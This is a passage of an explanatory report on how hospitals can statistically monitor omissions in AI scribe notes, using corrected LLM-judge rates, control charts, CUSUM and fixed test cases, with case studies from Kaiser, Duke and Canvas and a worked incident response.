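Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. It removes the bias but can't restore the information that the checker lost. To compare two periods with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the number of notes needed from each period is about

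*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the flagged rates before and after. The next table applies this to the rise from 18% to 24%, using the rates that Fox and colleagues measured on the benchmark and on notes from commercial scribes.

| Who or what counts omissions | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Notes needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|
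| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 0% | 720 |
| Long prompt, benchmark | 36.9% | 6.2% | 5,100 |
| Separate stages, benchmark | 24.6% | 2.7% | 6,100 |
| Long prompt, commercial notes, original threshold | 85.1% | 44.2% | 6,500 |
| Long prompt, commercial notes, new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% | 5,800 |

The AI checker may still be cheaper. At about 5 cents a note, checking 5,100 notes with the long prompt would cost roughly $255. Clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues needed 11.4 minutes per document. At that rate, people would take 137 hours to check 720 notes, and they, too, would miss some omissions.

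The benchmark's detection rates don't transfer to real notes, so a hospital has to measure its own. At the original threshold, the checker would flag about 52% of notes like the commercial ones, 18% of which had an omission. Correcting that figure with the benchmark's rates would give an omission rate of 148%. The hospital would also need separate measurements for each product, since the long prompt's false alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes.

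Measuring the checker's sensitivity (*s*) and false alarm rate (*f*) takes a lot of human review. Suppose reviewers check 560 random notes and find omissions in about 100. Counting those directly gives an omission rate of 18%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. If the hospital instead uses the 560 notes only to measure *s* and *f*, and then corrects the flagged rate for all its other notes, the margin is about 8 points, however many notes the checker reads. The margin is wider because the correction divides by *s* − *f*, here only 0.307, which magnifies any error in the measured rates.

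A better method is to start from the reviewers' count and use the checker only to adjust it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tests a version called PPI++:

*r* = *r*(reviewed) + λ × [*p*(all notes) − *p*(reviewed)]

If the checker flags a larger share of all notes than of the reviewed ones, the reviewed sample was probably slightly better than average, so the formula raises the estimate. The weight λ is small when the checker is poor. At the benchmark's rates, the adjustment would let the hospital review only about 13% fewer notes for the same margin of error, so an AI checker this weak is more useful for noticing a change than for measuring the rate. As long as its sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same, a lasting rise in the flagged rate means that omissions have become more common, even if the hospital knows those two rates only roughly.

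### Control charts

Monthly counts of omissions go up and down even when nothing has changed. Statisticians call this scatter common-cause variation, and they call a change with a specific cause, such as a software update, special-cause variation. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts to tell the two apart. A control chart plots a figure over time between two limits, and a point outside the limits raises an alarm.

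For a rate *r* based on *n* notes a month, the usual control limits are *r* ± 3√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). With a normal rate of 18% and 100 notes a month, the limits are about 6.5% and 29.5%, so a month with 30 or more omissions would raise an alarm. A false alarm of this kind would happen about once in 35 years, but if the true rate rose to 24%, the chart would take ten months on average to detect the change.

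A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects an increase faster because it adds up small excesses. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons' results, gives the standard version for yes-or-no outcomes. The hospital chooses a normal omission rate θ₀ and a higher rate θ₁ that it wants to detect. Each note with an omission adds ln(θ₁/θ₀) to a running score, and each note without one adds ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)), which is negative. The score can't fall below zero, so a long run of notes without omissions can't offset a later increase.

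For omission rates of 18% and 24%, a note with an omission adds 0.288 to the CUSUM and a note without one subtracts 0.076. With 100 notes a month, this is equivalent, apart from a change of scale, to adding each month's number of omissions minus 20.9. In the hypothetical series below, the supplier updates the scribe at the start of June, and the CUSUM raises an alarm when it passes 8.

| Month | Omissions in 100 notes | Outside the control limits? | CUSUM |
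|---|---|---|---|
| January | 17 | No | 0 |
| February | 20 | No | 0 |
| March | 16 | No | 0 |
| April | 19 | No | 0 |
| May | 18 | No | 0 |
| June | 23 | No | 2.1 |
| July | 25 | No | 6.2 |
| August | 22 | No | 7.3 |
| September | 26 | No | 12.4 (alarm) |

Four slightly bad months in a row look alarming even though no single month does. With this limit, the CUSUM would detect such a rise after three or four months on average and raise a false alarm about once in seven years. If the hospital raised the limit until false alarms were as rare as on the control chart, the CUSUM would still take only about five months to detect the rise.

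Some hospitals already use control charts for other kinds of AI. *State of the AI* describes a radiology team that monitors usage, failures and data drift every week and uses control charts to investigate possible problems. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* used control charts to track a tool that predicts blood culture results across 3,035 emergency department visits. The tool's accuracy stayed within the control limits, but the share of patients admitted to hospital fell outside them. Charts of visit length, language or specialty could likewise show that a scribe is being used for a different mix of visits, which may explain a change in its omission rate.

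### The cost of looking too often

A monitor that runs an ordinary significance test each month and acts when the p-value falls below 5% has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the tool never changes. This assumes that each month's test is independent. More frequent testing raises the chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a standard test for changes in an LLM judge, run after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

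Methods designed for continuous monitoring are tuned by choosing an average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm. Raising it makes the monitor slower to notice real changes. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that any deployed language model needs this kind of monitoring, because the question after launch is whether its behaviour has changed. Xie also warns that successive interactions with a model depend on one another, which simple charts don't account for. With such a chart, a week of notes from one unusual clinic could set off a false alarm.

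Charts also require the hospital to decide in advance what to count. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, developed a monitor that works out what is changing as it goes along. After each note it forms a hypothesis from the notes so far, such as that drafts are getting shorter. It then measures how much better the next note fits the hypothesis than a fixed set of notes from before monitoring began. If the difference is *d*, its score *M* becomes

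*M*(new) = (1 + *M*(old)) × (1 + λ*d*)

Here λ is a small fixed stake, as in a bet. Good predictions make the score grow quickly, and bad ones shrink it. If the alarm is set to go off at a score of 1,000, the monitor will process at least about 1,000 notes, on average, before a false alarm. In theory this holds only when the comparison set is large, but in tests a comparison set of 30 notes was enough.

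The researchers tried the method on AI scribe drafts and clinicians' edits in the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, using notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update. It detected the update faster than monitors that measured a fixed quantity. A version that writes descriptions of the changes showed that clinicians restructured notes and deleted unnecessary text less often after the update. Many of the rheumatologists had also noticed better structure and less clutter.

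A monitor like this could reveal an update that the supplier hadn't announced. Zhou and colleagues say that unannounced updates are common. But the monitor wouldn't show whether the change was an improvement. A drop in deletions could mean that the scribe has stopped including clutter or that it now leaves out more of everything, so someone would still have to compare a sample of the new notes with their sources.

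### When an update also changes the checker's accuracy

The correction for an imperfect checker assumes that the checker's sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same, but an update to the scribe can change both. A new version may write in a different style or leave out different kinds of fact. For example, if it drops allergies from the allergy section but mentions them in the plan, the long prompt will miss nearly all of these omissions. The table shows three possible results of an update. The last column is the omission rate the hospital would calculate if it kept using the old sensitivity and false alarm rate.

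| | True omission rate | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Flagged | Calculated omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 18% | 36.9% | 6.2% | 11.7% | 18% |
| More omissions, same checker accuracy | 24% | 36.9% | 6.2% | 13.6% | 24% |
| More omissions, harder to detect | 24% | 27.0% | 6.2% | 11.2% | 16% |
| Same omissions, more false alarms | 18% | 36.9% | 9.0% | 14.0% | 25% |

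In the third row, the hospital would conclude that the update had improved the notes when it had made them considerably worse. In the last row, it might ask the supplier to reverse a harmless update.

Fiedler found an error of this kind in real data, where an LLM judge marked two language models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the difference between the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Fiedler reports that using one model's correction for both can give a confident result in the wrong direction.

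The checker's sensitivity can also fall because the hospital or supplier has relied on it too much. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a team that tries several prompts and keeps the one its AI judge scores highest favours errors that the judge overlooks. The flagged rate would fall after each round of improvements, partly because the checker couldn't find the remaining omissions.

The checker is itself a language model, and its supplier may update it too, so a chart of flagged notes can't show whether the scribe or the checker has changed.

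### Rerunning fixed test cases

A hospital can tell these explanations apart by keeping a set of test cases and rerunning them whenever the scribe or the checker changes version. It needs to run two different tests.

To test the checker, the hospital keeps a set of old notes that clinicians have labelled and runs the current checker on them again. The notes and labels never change, so a lasting change in the results must come from the checker. Li turned this idea into a continuous monitor, which regularly includes labelled cases among those the checker scores and tracks whether the gap between the checker's scores and the human ones is growing. If this gap triggers an alarm before the main monitor does, or soon afterwards, the system treats the checker as the cause.

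Li tested the method by replacing one version of Google's Gemini model with another as the judge. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test. When the judge instead received stricter instructions, which also set off the main monitor, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The data weren't clinical, and real updates may be subtler.

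To test whether the checker works on a new scribe's notes, the hospital needs a fixed set of consultations, either acted or recorded from real ones with permission, and a list of the important facts in each. Old notes can't be used for this because the old scribe wrote them. After an update, the new scribe writes a note for every consultation, and reviewers count the omissions. The hospital then runs the checker on the same notes to see whether its sensitivity has changed.

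Reusing the same consultations also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old version leaves out something important in 36 of 200 consultations and the new version does so in 48. If each version were tested on a separate sample of 200, chance would produce a difference this large about 14% of the time. But if both were tested on the same 200, and the new version corrected important omissions in 5 notes and introduced them in 17 others, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 2% of the time. Because a scribe's output varies between runs, the hospital should run each consultation several times with each version.

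A fixed set of test cases can't show that clinicians have stopped saying their findings aloud or that a clinic has started seeing different patients, so the hospital still has to sample current notes. The cases also become less useful as developers learn from them. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that even a sealed test set stops being independent once its results guide revisions. A hospital could keep some cases private and add serious failures as it finds them, so it can tell if an old fault returns.

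The hospital needs the version numbers to know when to rerun the cases, which is one reason to log them. If the supplier doesn't announce updates, the hospital could rerun a few cases every week.

### Rare but severe omissions

The omissions that matter most may be too rare to track this way. If an omission occurs once in 1,000 notes, the chance that a sample of *n* notes contains at least one is 1 − 0.999^*n*. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 notes, which would take 570 hours to review at 11.4 minutes each. Reviewers who catch only half of such omissions would have to read about 6,000 notes for the same chance of finding one.

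If reviewers find no severe omissions in *n* notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 3% for an audit of 100 notes. In the UC Davis pilot, 3 of 356 drafts had an omission of the highest severity, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to about 2.5%.

Noticing an increase is even harder. To detect a doubling from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, with the same error risks as before, a reviewer who made no mistakes would need to read about 23,500 notes from each period. Few hospitals could review that many by hand, so a monthly rate is unlikely to show that severe omissions have doubled.

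Hospitals can look for severe omissions where they are most likely. For example, software could pick out every visit in which the transcript mentions an allergy, a blood thinner or an urgent referral, and check whether the note mentions it too. If these visits made up one in 20 of the total but contained half of all severe omissions, a reviewer would find ten times as many per note read as in a random sample. This sample wouldn't give an overall rate without reweighting, but one confirmed case can be enough to justify an investigation. Hospitals that use the same product could also combine their audits, provided they use the same definitions and record which version wrote each note.

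### One monitor for many tools, or one for each?

A hospital may have several tools that summarise, each with too few audited documents to show a trend. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose capability-based monitoring. A hospital groups its tools by abilities such as summarising, translating or extracting information, and tracks each ability across all the tools that rely on it and share the same underlying model.

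Their argument starts with how the models are trained. A traditional clinical model, such as one that predicts sepsis, is trained for a single task on data from a particular group of patients, so its developers can expect it to get worse as patients change. A large language model wasn't trained for any one hospital task. Many tools may use the same model, so a weakness in it can appear in all of them at once.

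Kellogg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary hospital that uses three AI tools to write hospital-course summaries, visit notes and discharge instructions. Each tool gets only a few reports of missing information. Combined, the reports clearly show that information goes missing when the input exceeds a certain length. The hospital shortens the input to all three tools, which solves the problem in each.

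Pooling documents from several tools makes a rise in omissions easier to detect when all the tools get worse together. If reviewers check 250 documents from each of three tools, the combined 750 are enough to detect a shared rise from 18% to 24%, but the 250 from any one tool would not be.

If only one tool gets worse, pooling results across tools makes the change harder to detect. If the omission rate rises from 18% to 24% in one of three equally used tools, the combined rate rises only to 20%. Reviewers would need about 6,000 documents per period, or 2,000 from each tool, to detect that rise, compared with 720 from the faulty tool alone. Li found the same effect in an experiment where quality fell slightly in only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when the main judge scored 30% of the items, but one that tracked each topic separately did.

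Drafting tools also differ in their sources and in who is likely to catch an omission, which makes a combined omission rate hard to interpret. The tools may come from different suppliers, who don't always disclose which model they use or when they change it. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that a fix for one tool may not suit another. They expect the riskiest uses to need their own monitoring, but think these will be a minority.

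Hospitals also have to make decisions about individual tools. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring partly as support for deciding which systems to update. A hospital can't tell from a combined omission rate for summarising whether to update its scribe or its discharge tool.

For omissions, a separate chart for each tool seems better, with a combined chart as an extra check for faults the tools share. The hospital can build the combined chart from the same reviews, as long as it records each tool's results separately. More charts mean more false alarms. If each of 12 charts raises one every seven years, the hospital will get one about every seven months. It can raise the alarm limits to compensate, but it will then notice real changes later. Alternatively, it can accept the extra alarms if someone has time to investigate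 them.

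## Who would run the monitoring, and what happens when it finds a failure?

The hospital is the best candidate to run the monitoring because it can obtain both the drafts and their sources, and can stop using the tool. But it needs clinicians to report problems, suppliers to fix many of them, and someone with no stake in the result to recheck some of the counts. A few health systems and one supplier have described their arrangements for this, which led to fixes, though mostly for faults that a reader could see in the draft.

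### What each candidate can see and change

| Candidate | What it can see | What it can change | What it stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing clinician | The visit, the draft and the final note | The note | Saves time by signing quickly, but is responsible for the note |
| Hospital's AI committee and safety team | Incident reports, plus drafts and sources if the contract gives access | Prompts, training, who may use the tool, and whether to pause it | Wants safe records, but has paid for the tool and may have promised savings |
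| Drafting tool's supplier | Drafts, edits and ratings from many hospitals, and every model version | The model, the prompts and the software | Can improve its product, but could lose sales by publishing a high error rate |
| Record system's supplier | Who opened, changed or copied each note | Logging, and how drafts and corrections appear on screen | Often sells drafting tools of its own |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever sample the hospital or supplier hands over | Nothing directly | Has no tool to defend, but depends on whoever pays and may sell checking software |
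| Patient safety organisation | Reports from many hospitals | Nothing directly, though it can issue warnings | Has little stake in any product, but needs hospitals to keep reporting |

The cheapest option is to have clinicians audit their own notes. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a medical group that did this with randomly chosen notes. The clinicians considered the scribe safe as long as somebody reviewed each note before submitting it. But a doctor who forgot an allergy when signing a note probably won't remember it during an audit, unless the audit includes listening to the recording.

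Suppliers can see faults that are too rare for one hospital to notice. According to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026), Abridge tests new versions of its scribe against old ones, then monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments. If the scribe omits one kind of fact twice a month at each of 50 hospitals, Abridge could have 100 examples a month while each hospital has two. But it would have only the omissions that clinicians corrected or reported, and a hospital can't easily check what a supplier chooses to tell it.

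The hospital has its own conflict of interest, because the people who chose the tool may not want to hear that it works badly. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), therefore recommends two teams with as few members in common as possible. The deployment team includes someone who knows the clinical work and someone who knows the technology. A separate governance team reviews its plans and oversees the tool. A hospital that buys the tool from a supplier still needs its own technology owner, who in some hospitals is a member of the IT staff.

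Joyce and colleagues also want each hospital to name the people who review monitoring results, manage version updates and make the final safety decisions, and to reassign these duties when someone leaves. The federal office for health IT policy (ASTP, 2025) found in a survey of US hospitals that three quarters had several bodies accountable for evaluating predictive AI, which estimates risks rather than writing text. Several bodies can check one another, but each can also assume that another is dealing with a problem.

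### Kaiser Permanente's ten-week pilot

Kaiser Permanente, a health system with 40 hospitals and about 600 medical offices, tested an ambient scribe in early 2024 before offering it to clinicians across the organisation. Greene, a Kaiser science writer, reports in *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* that the pilot recruited more than 1,000 physicians and covered 63,000 visits. The quality team included physicians, administrators, safety officers and evaluators.

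The team relied on user feedback. Physicians gave star ratings for 14% of visits, or about 8,800. They gave four or five stars to 78% of these and one or two stars to 7%. Two members of the team read more than 3,600 written comments. The team also received 1,252 responses to a questionnaire about the quality of the drafts. The drafts scored an average of 4.35 out of 5, and they scored lowest on thoroughness.

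Some users said the scribe left out information, confused speakers or made wrong assumptions. The team reported such problems to the supplier throughout the pilot, and the supplier quickly improved the scribe. Each specialty received its own findings so it could adapt the scribe to its visits, and Kaiser used the results to train physicians. Executives also used the team's analysis in deciding to continue the rollout. By the time of Greene's account, clinicians had used the scribe in more than 4 million visits.

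This is a good example of a hospital acting quickly on feedback, but it is weak evidence of how many omissions the physicians missed. If the drafts had omitted something as often as those at UC Davis did (18%), more than 11,000 would have been faulty, about three times the number of comments the two readers reviewed on all subjects. Kaiser also doesn't keep the audio, so nobody can later check a suspicious note against the recording.

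Some gaps would be hard to find even with a transcript. Paul Boyer, a Kaiser psychotherapist in Oakland, told KFF Health News in 2026 that the Abridge scribe Kaiser now uses misses emotional tone, and that he and his colleagues correct its notes. How a manic patient speaks can matter more than what they say, and a transcript records only the words.

### Duke's staged approval

Duke Health in North Carolina built its own tool, Scout, which searches a patient's chart and writes summaries, answers and draft documents with links to the evidence. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes its first 11 months, in which 2,635 people used it for 80,465 tasks. Duke started with a randomised trial and a limited launch, then carried out a security review and obtained approval from its compliance office and its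 committee on clinical algorithms. In July 2026, it opened Scout to 8,306 accounts. Each user must first take a course of about 11 minutes.

Users can save a prompt and share it with colleagues. Duke asks for more evidence as more people use the prompt.

| Stage | Users | Evidence required | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval, but the user must check every output | The user |
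| Trial | About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance across at least 5 patients | Local team |
| Limited launch | About 6 to 20 | At least 30 runs checked for the same qualities and for safety, plus teaching material | Local team, with central review |
| Duke Approved | Everyone eligible | Continuing automated fact-checks, consistency checks and audits by an LLM judge | Central governance |

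The idea is sensible, because a bad prompt does more damage when hundreds of people use it. But the early thresholds are weak tests for omissions. A prompt that leaves out something important in 18% of charts would still have a 37% chance of getting through five patients without an omission. Thirty clean runs in a row would be much better evidence, but still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

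Most use of Scout also falls outside the later stages. By 6 August, users had saved 752 prompts, and two of them had completed approval for the whole health system. Saved prompts accounted for 19% of tasks. For the rest, Duke depends on the person who typed the question to notice a bad answer. Duke logs every task with its response and citations, so reviewers can sample the results later. After the security review, it also began sending prompts and responses to a separate logging system so that others could verify the logs.

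Duke found two serious defects before the system-wide launch. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary prompt noticed that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians describe doses could spot the error. The developers told the model to copy medication information word for word and not to calculate doses. They made this change first in the prompt being tested and eventually in the instructions that apply to all of Scout. No faulty summary had entered a patient's chart.

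In May, the developers found that part of the search could fail after Scout had checked that it had evidence but before it wrote the answer. In principle, Scout could have given an unsupported answer. They moved the check to just before Scout writes the answer and added two tests that run before every release. Sorting informal reports had become too slow, so they also added an error-reporting form to the tool.

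Neither defect was an omission. Scout did well on completeness in its trial, and a review of 187 of its claims found none that were fabricated. But the automated audits at the last stage use an LLM judge to screen outputs before people look at them. If the judge overlooks a missing fact, as judges usually did in the benchmark by Fox and colleagues, a person may never see that output.

Stanford Medicine also developed its own assistant, ChatEHR, which Yeh and colleagues consider the closest published equivalent. A hospital that builds its own tool has the full logs and can change the prompts without waiting for a supplier. But its developers may end up judging their own work. Keyes and colleagues, who work at Stanford, expect monitoring to show whether a tool is still useful as well as whether it is safe. A separate team is more likely than the developers to report that a tool is unsafe or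 no longer useful.

### Canvas Medical's tests before each release

Canvas Medical, which makes a record system and a scribe called Hyperscribe, ties users' complaints to tests of each new version. Over three months in late 2025, clinicians left 107 comments while using the scribe for real patients. Staff linked each comment to a record of its investigation, then decided whether it called for a change to the software, a new feature, different settings or better instructions for the clinician.

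The most common complaints were about the scribe's attempts to turn speech into chart entries, which Shah and colleagues call command generation. Many were in effect about omissions. One clinician praised the patient history but said the plan was a single sentence. The developers changed how the scribe detects instructions and let clinicians specify the structure they wanted. After the November release, complaints about thin plans almost disappeared.

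The share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The percentages are consistent with as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. Users who had given up on the scribe would not have left comments, and the users were early adopters, who may be unusually willing to write them.

Canvas's tests before release are more systematic and use a set of 823 cases, mostly from real visits. Twenty clinicians read the transcripts and histories and wrote criteria for what a good note on each case should contain, so a note loses points if it leaves out something they considered important. Each new version writes ten notes per case, and an AI model scores them. This is close to the fixed set of test cases described earlier.

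The test may miss subtle omissions because of how its criteria were selected. Canvas accepted a clinician's criteria only if the AI scorer, using them, consistently ranked the clinician's favourite note above the worst one. This keeps out vague criteria, but it may also keep out good ones that the scorer can't apply. Canvas also funded the clinicians' work and employs several of the researchers. It has published the scribe's code and plans to publish the data, so an outside evaluator could run the same cases with a different scorer.

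### What most health systems track

Published studies of AI scribes measure clinician satisfaction much more often than they check whether the notes are complete. A review in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026 covered 52 studies published since 2023. According to Yesil (2026), in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*, clinicians were consistently satisfied, but few studies formally audited accuracy. Those that did found substantial error rates and recurring omissions. Hardly any study in real clinical settings tracked errors systematically or graded their potential for harm.

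The review covered only what researchers published, and a hospital may run audits that it never writes up, so Yesil's conclusion that health systems are ignoring basic safety goes further than the evidence. The reviewers also proposed a checklist, REDI-ADS, with one tier of requirements to meet before a scribe goes into use and another for safety monitoring afterwards. If hospitals adopted it, their results would be easier to compare.

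Hospital surveys are more direct evidence, but the best one covers predictive AI. ASTP found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Most of those hospitals checked accuracy and bias and did some monitoring after launch, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. Drafting tools are probably harder to monitor, because a hospital can compare a predicted readmission with what happened to the patient, but the record doesn't show what a note should have said.

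Some health systems are still deciding what to measure. The University of California, San Francisco, took possible measures for its scribe from the literature and used a consensus process to choose a feasible first set, giving priority to safety, equity and effects on workflow (UCSF's *Overview of Approach*). At Bryan Health, another system that Joyce and colleagues describe, five groups each ask 12 questions about a tool before anyone uses it. Bryan Health is still preparing its criteria for overseeing tools after launch.

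### Can a small hospital afford this?

A small hospital could probably run a basic audit, but not a programme like Duke's or Canvas's. Canvas's clinicians spent 919 hours on its test cases, and the computing cost about $25,000 for seven versions, or $3,600 each. The computing is a modest expense, but few small hospitals could spare that much clinician time.

They also start with less experience. Healthcare Dive reports that 86% of hospitals in larger health systems used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent ones. In a discussion published by the American Hospital Association (2026), Amy McDaniel of Iowa Specialty Hospital, a small independent hospital, said that AI oversight there is largely part of cybersecurity. Cybersecurity staff can detect leaks of patient data, but they aren't trained to notice that a note omits an allergy. Legal scholars writing in *JAMA*, as summarised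 by Periop Leader (2025), say that many community hospitals may be unable to follow national guidance from accreditors and industry, which calls for committees, local testing and continuous monitoring.

The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026) advises rural hospitals to question suppliers' claims, run a pilot first and revalidate every AI tool once a year. That is a reasonable minimum for a tool that seldom changes. With an AI scribe, however, a bad update could go undetected for almost a year, so a hospital should also run a short test whenever the version changes.

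*Beyond Time Saved* suggests a less labor-intensive routine for clinics that includes checking about one note in 20, looking more closely at complex visits and asking patients. A clinic with five doctors who each see 20 patients on 20 days a month would produce 2,000 notes and check 100. At 11.4 minutes per check, the average in the study by Bedi and colleagues, this would take one person 19 hours a month, or about half of one working week. Checking 100 notes a month can detect a rise in omissions from 18% to 24% after three or four months on average, as in the earlier CUSUM chart example.

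Small hospitals could do better by sharing the work. Several that use the same scribe could pay for one set of acted consultations, take turns running it, and pool their audit results. Joyce and colleagues point to an American College of Radiology registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools and shows each participating organisation how its own tools are performing. To build a similar registry for scribes, hospitals would have to agree on what counts as an omission, which is harder than agreeing on most radiology results.

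### From a detected omission to a corrected record

Suppose instead that the note from Anna Reed's visit on 9 March had been in that month's audit sample. On 25 March, before any doctor has prescribed her an anti-inflammatory, a reviewer listens to the recording, hears her say that aspirin once made her throat swell, and sees that the signed note doesn't mention it.

The reviewer first has to decide how urgent the failure is. A hospital could use grades like those in the UC Davis pilot and agree in advance on what response each grade requires. The table shows one possible scheme.

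| Grade | Example | Action on the record | Action on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | Aspirin reaction missing | Contact the patient and correct the record the same day; trace every copy | Search for similar cases at once and consider a pause |
| 2 or 3 | Discussion of home safety missing | Ask the signing clinician to correct the note within a few days | Report to the supplier and add a test case |
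| 0 or 1 | Use of a supplement missing | Correct at the next visit if it still matters | Count it in the monthly rate |

Reed's case goes in the top row. Her doctor phones her the same day, confirms with her what happened when she took aspirin and explains that the note left it out. The call satisfies a duty to be honest, and it also lets Reed warn the next doctor or pharmacist until the clinic has corrected every copy of the record. She may also know of other mistakes, especially if she has read the note online.

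The doctor then adds a dated correction to the note, saying that Reed mentioned the reaction on 9 March and confirmed it on 25 March. The original text should stay visible, because another doctor may already have relied on it. The doctor also has to add aspirin to the allergy list, which is still empty, because prescribing software generally checks that list. If the note had omitted a diagnosis, the doctor would update the problem list instead.

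#### Finding the copies

By 25 March, other documents may have the same gap. In *AI Scribe Safety*, an opinion letter in a medical informatics journal, Sorin and Klang (2026) argue that researchers should follow errors after a note is signed, into later notes, referrals, handovers, orders, patient instructions, registries and AI summaries. At each point, researchers would check whether the information was complete, whether anyone had corrected it and whether it had affected care. The letter has no data on how often omissions spread.

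An omission is harder to trace than a false statement. If Reed's note had wrongly said "previous stomach ulcer", the clinic could search her record for the word "ulcer" and correct each copy. It can't search for missing text, so it has to use the log of later reuse to find every document that drew on the note of 9 March, then read each one. If the log shows a referral letter to an orthopaedic team and one chart summary, the clinic sends that team a corrected letter, since they might well prescribe an anti-inflammatory. The clinic needs to replace the summary only if the system stored it, but it may need to message whoever read it.

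If the clinic had found the omission in November instead, it would have had eight months of documents to check. Some might have been at other hospitals, where the clinic had no access to the logs and could only send a correction and hope someone acted on it.

#### Looking for other patients

One missing allergy could be an isolated error or the first sign of a wider fault. According to the log, the clinic introduced its new "short note" prompt on 2 March. Suppose the prompt has produced 900 notes since then, and software finds that patients mentioned an allergy in 90 of the transcripts. Checking those 90 notes for the allergy might take two minutes each, or three hours in total.

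The reviewers also need to know how often the old prompt lost allergies. The supplier deletes recordings after 30 days, so on 25 March only about a week of recordings from before the change remains. As soon as the clinic suspects a fault, it should ask the supplier to suspend deletion. If it waits until the investigation is under way, it may no longer be possible to compare the two prompts.

The supplier needs the version number, the prompt, the relevant part of the transcript and the draft, with Reed's identity removed where possible. It can do little with a complaint that "the scribe misses allergies". Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals agree with suppliers on a process for reporting safety concerns and require them to point out version changes that could affect patients. *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), a trade article in Healthcare Innovation,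 describes shared responsibility and aligned incentives as crucial. A contract could help with both, for example by letting the hospital withhold part of the fee until the supplier has investigated a serious fault.

#### Pausing or rolling back

If the new prompt caused the problem, the clinic can restore the old one that afternoon. A fault in the model is harder to fix, because usually only the supplier can restore an earlier version, and that version may no longer be available. The clinic could then restrict the scribe, for example by turning it off for new patients, or require doctors to confirm allergies separately before they sign.

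Turning the scribe off completely can also carry risks. Doctors would have to write every note themselves, some of them after months of relying on drafts, and notes by clinicians also leave things out. A pause makes patients safer only if the notes doctors sign with the scribe are worse than the ones they would write without it. That seems likely when a fault repeatedly drops allergies, but it may not be when there is only a small rise in minor omissions.

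Joyce and colleagues recommend that before launch, hospitals write a plan for pausing the tool, including the thresholds that trigger a pause and how staff will work in the meantime. Otherwise the committee has to settle these questions during an emergency, when the people who depend on the tool have the strongest reasons to keep it running.

Before the clinic closes Reed's case, someone should check that the fix works. After a defect in their own tool, Duke's developers added tests to every release. The clinic could likewise add to its fixed test cases a consultation in which a patient mentions an allergy in passing.

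### Incident reports

Hospitals already have systems for staff to report falls, medication errors and near misses. Duke Health added an AI flag to its existing reporting form instead of building a separate system. When someone flags a report, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual safety review, along with the people responsible for the tool. Even if nobody was harmed, the reviewer records how severe the event was, what caused it and what staff did about it. Serious events go to the leaders of AI governance.

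Complaints that aren't safety events, such as a confusing layout, go into a separate list. Dashboards show how often each kind of problem occurs by tool, location and severity, with counts adjusted so that leaders can compare them. Nicoleta Economou, who co-wrote the white paper, works in the Duke programme it presents as an example. The paper gives no figures on how many events the flag has caught.

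Other hospitals can't learn from a failure that is reported only within the hospital where it happened. In August 2026, ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates medical technology, began accepting reports of suspected AI errors through its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports about devices since 1972. Anyone in healthcare can report an error confidentially and for free, whether or not it reached a patient. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate and share their findings with the person who reported it. If they find a safety risk, ECRI can issue a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. ECRI also runs a patient safety organisation, a federally certified body that analyses safety reports from hospitals, which has collected more than 8 million reports.

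With the announcement, ECRI published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. Ambient scribes were the AI tool respondents encountered most often.

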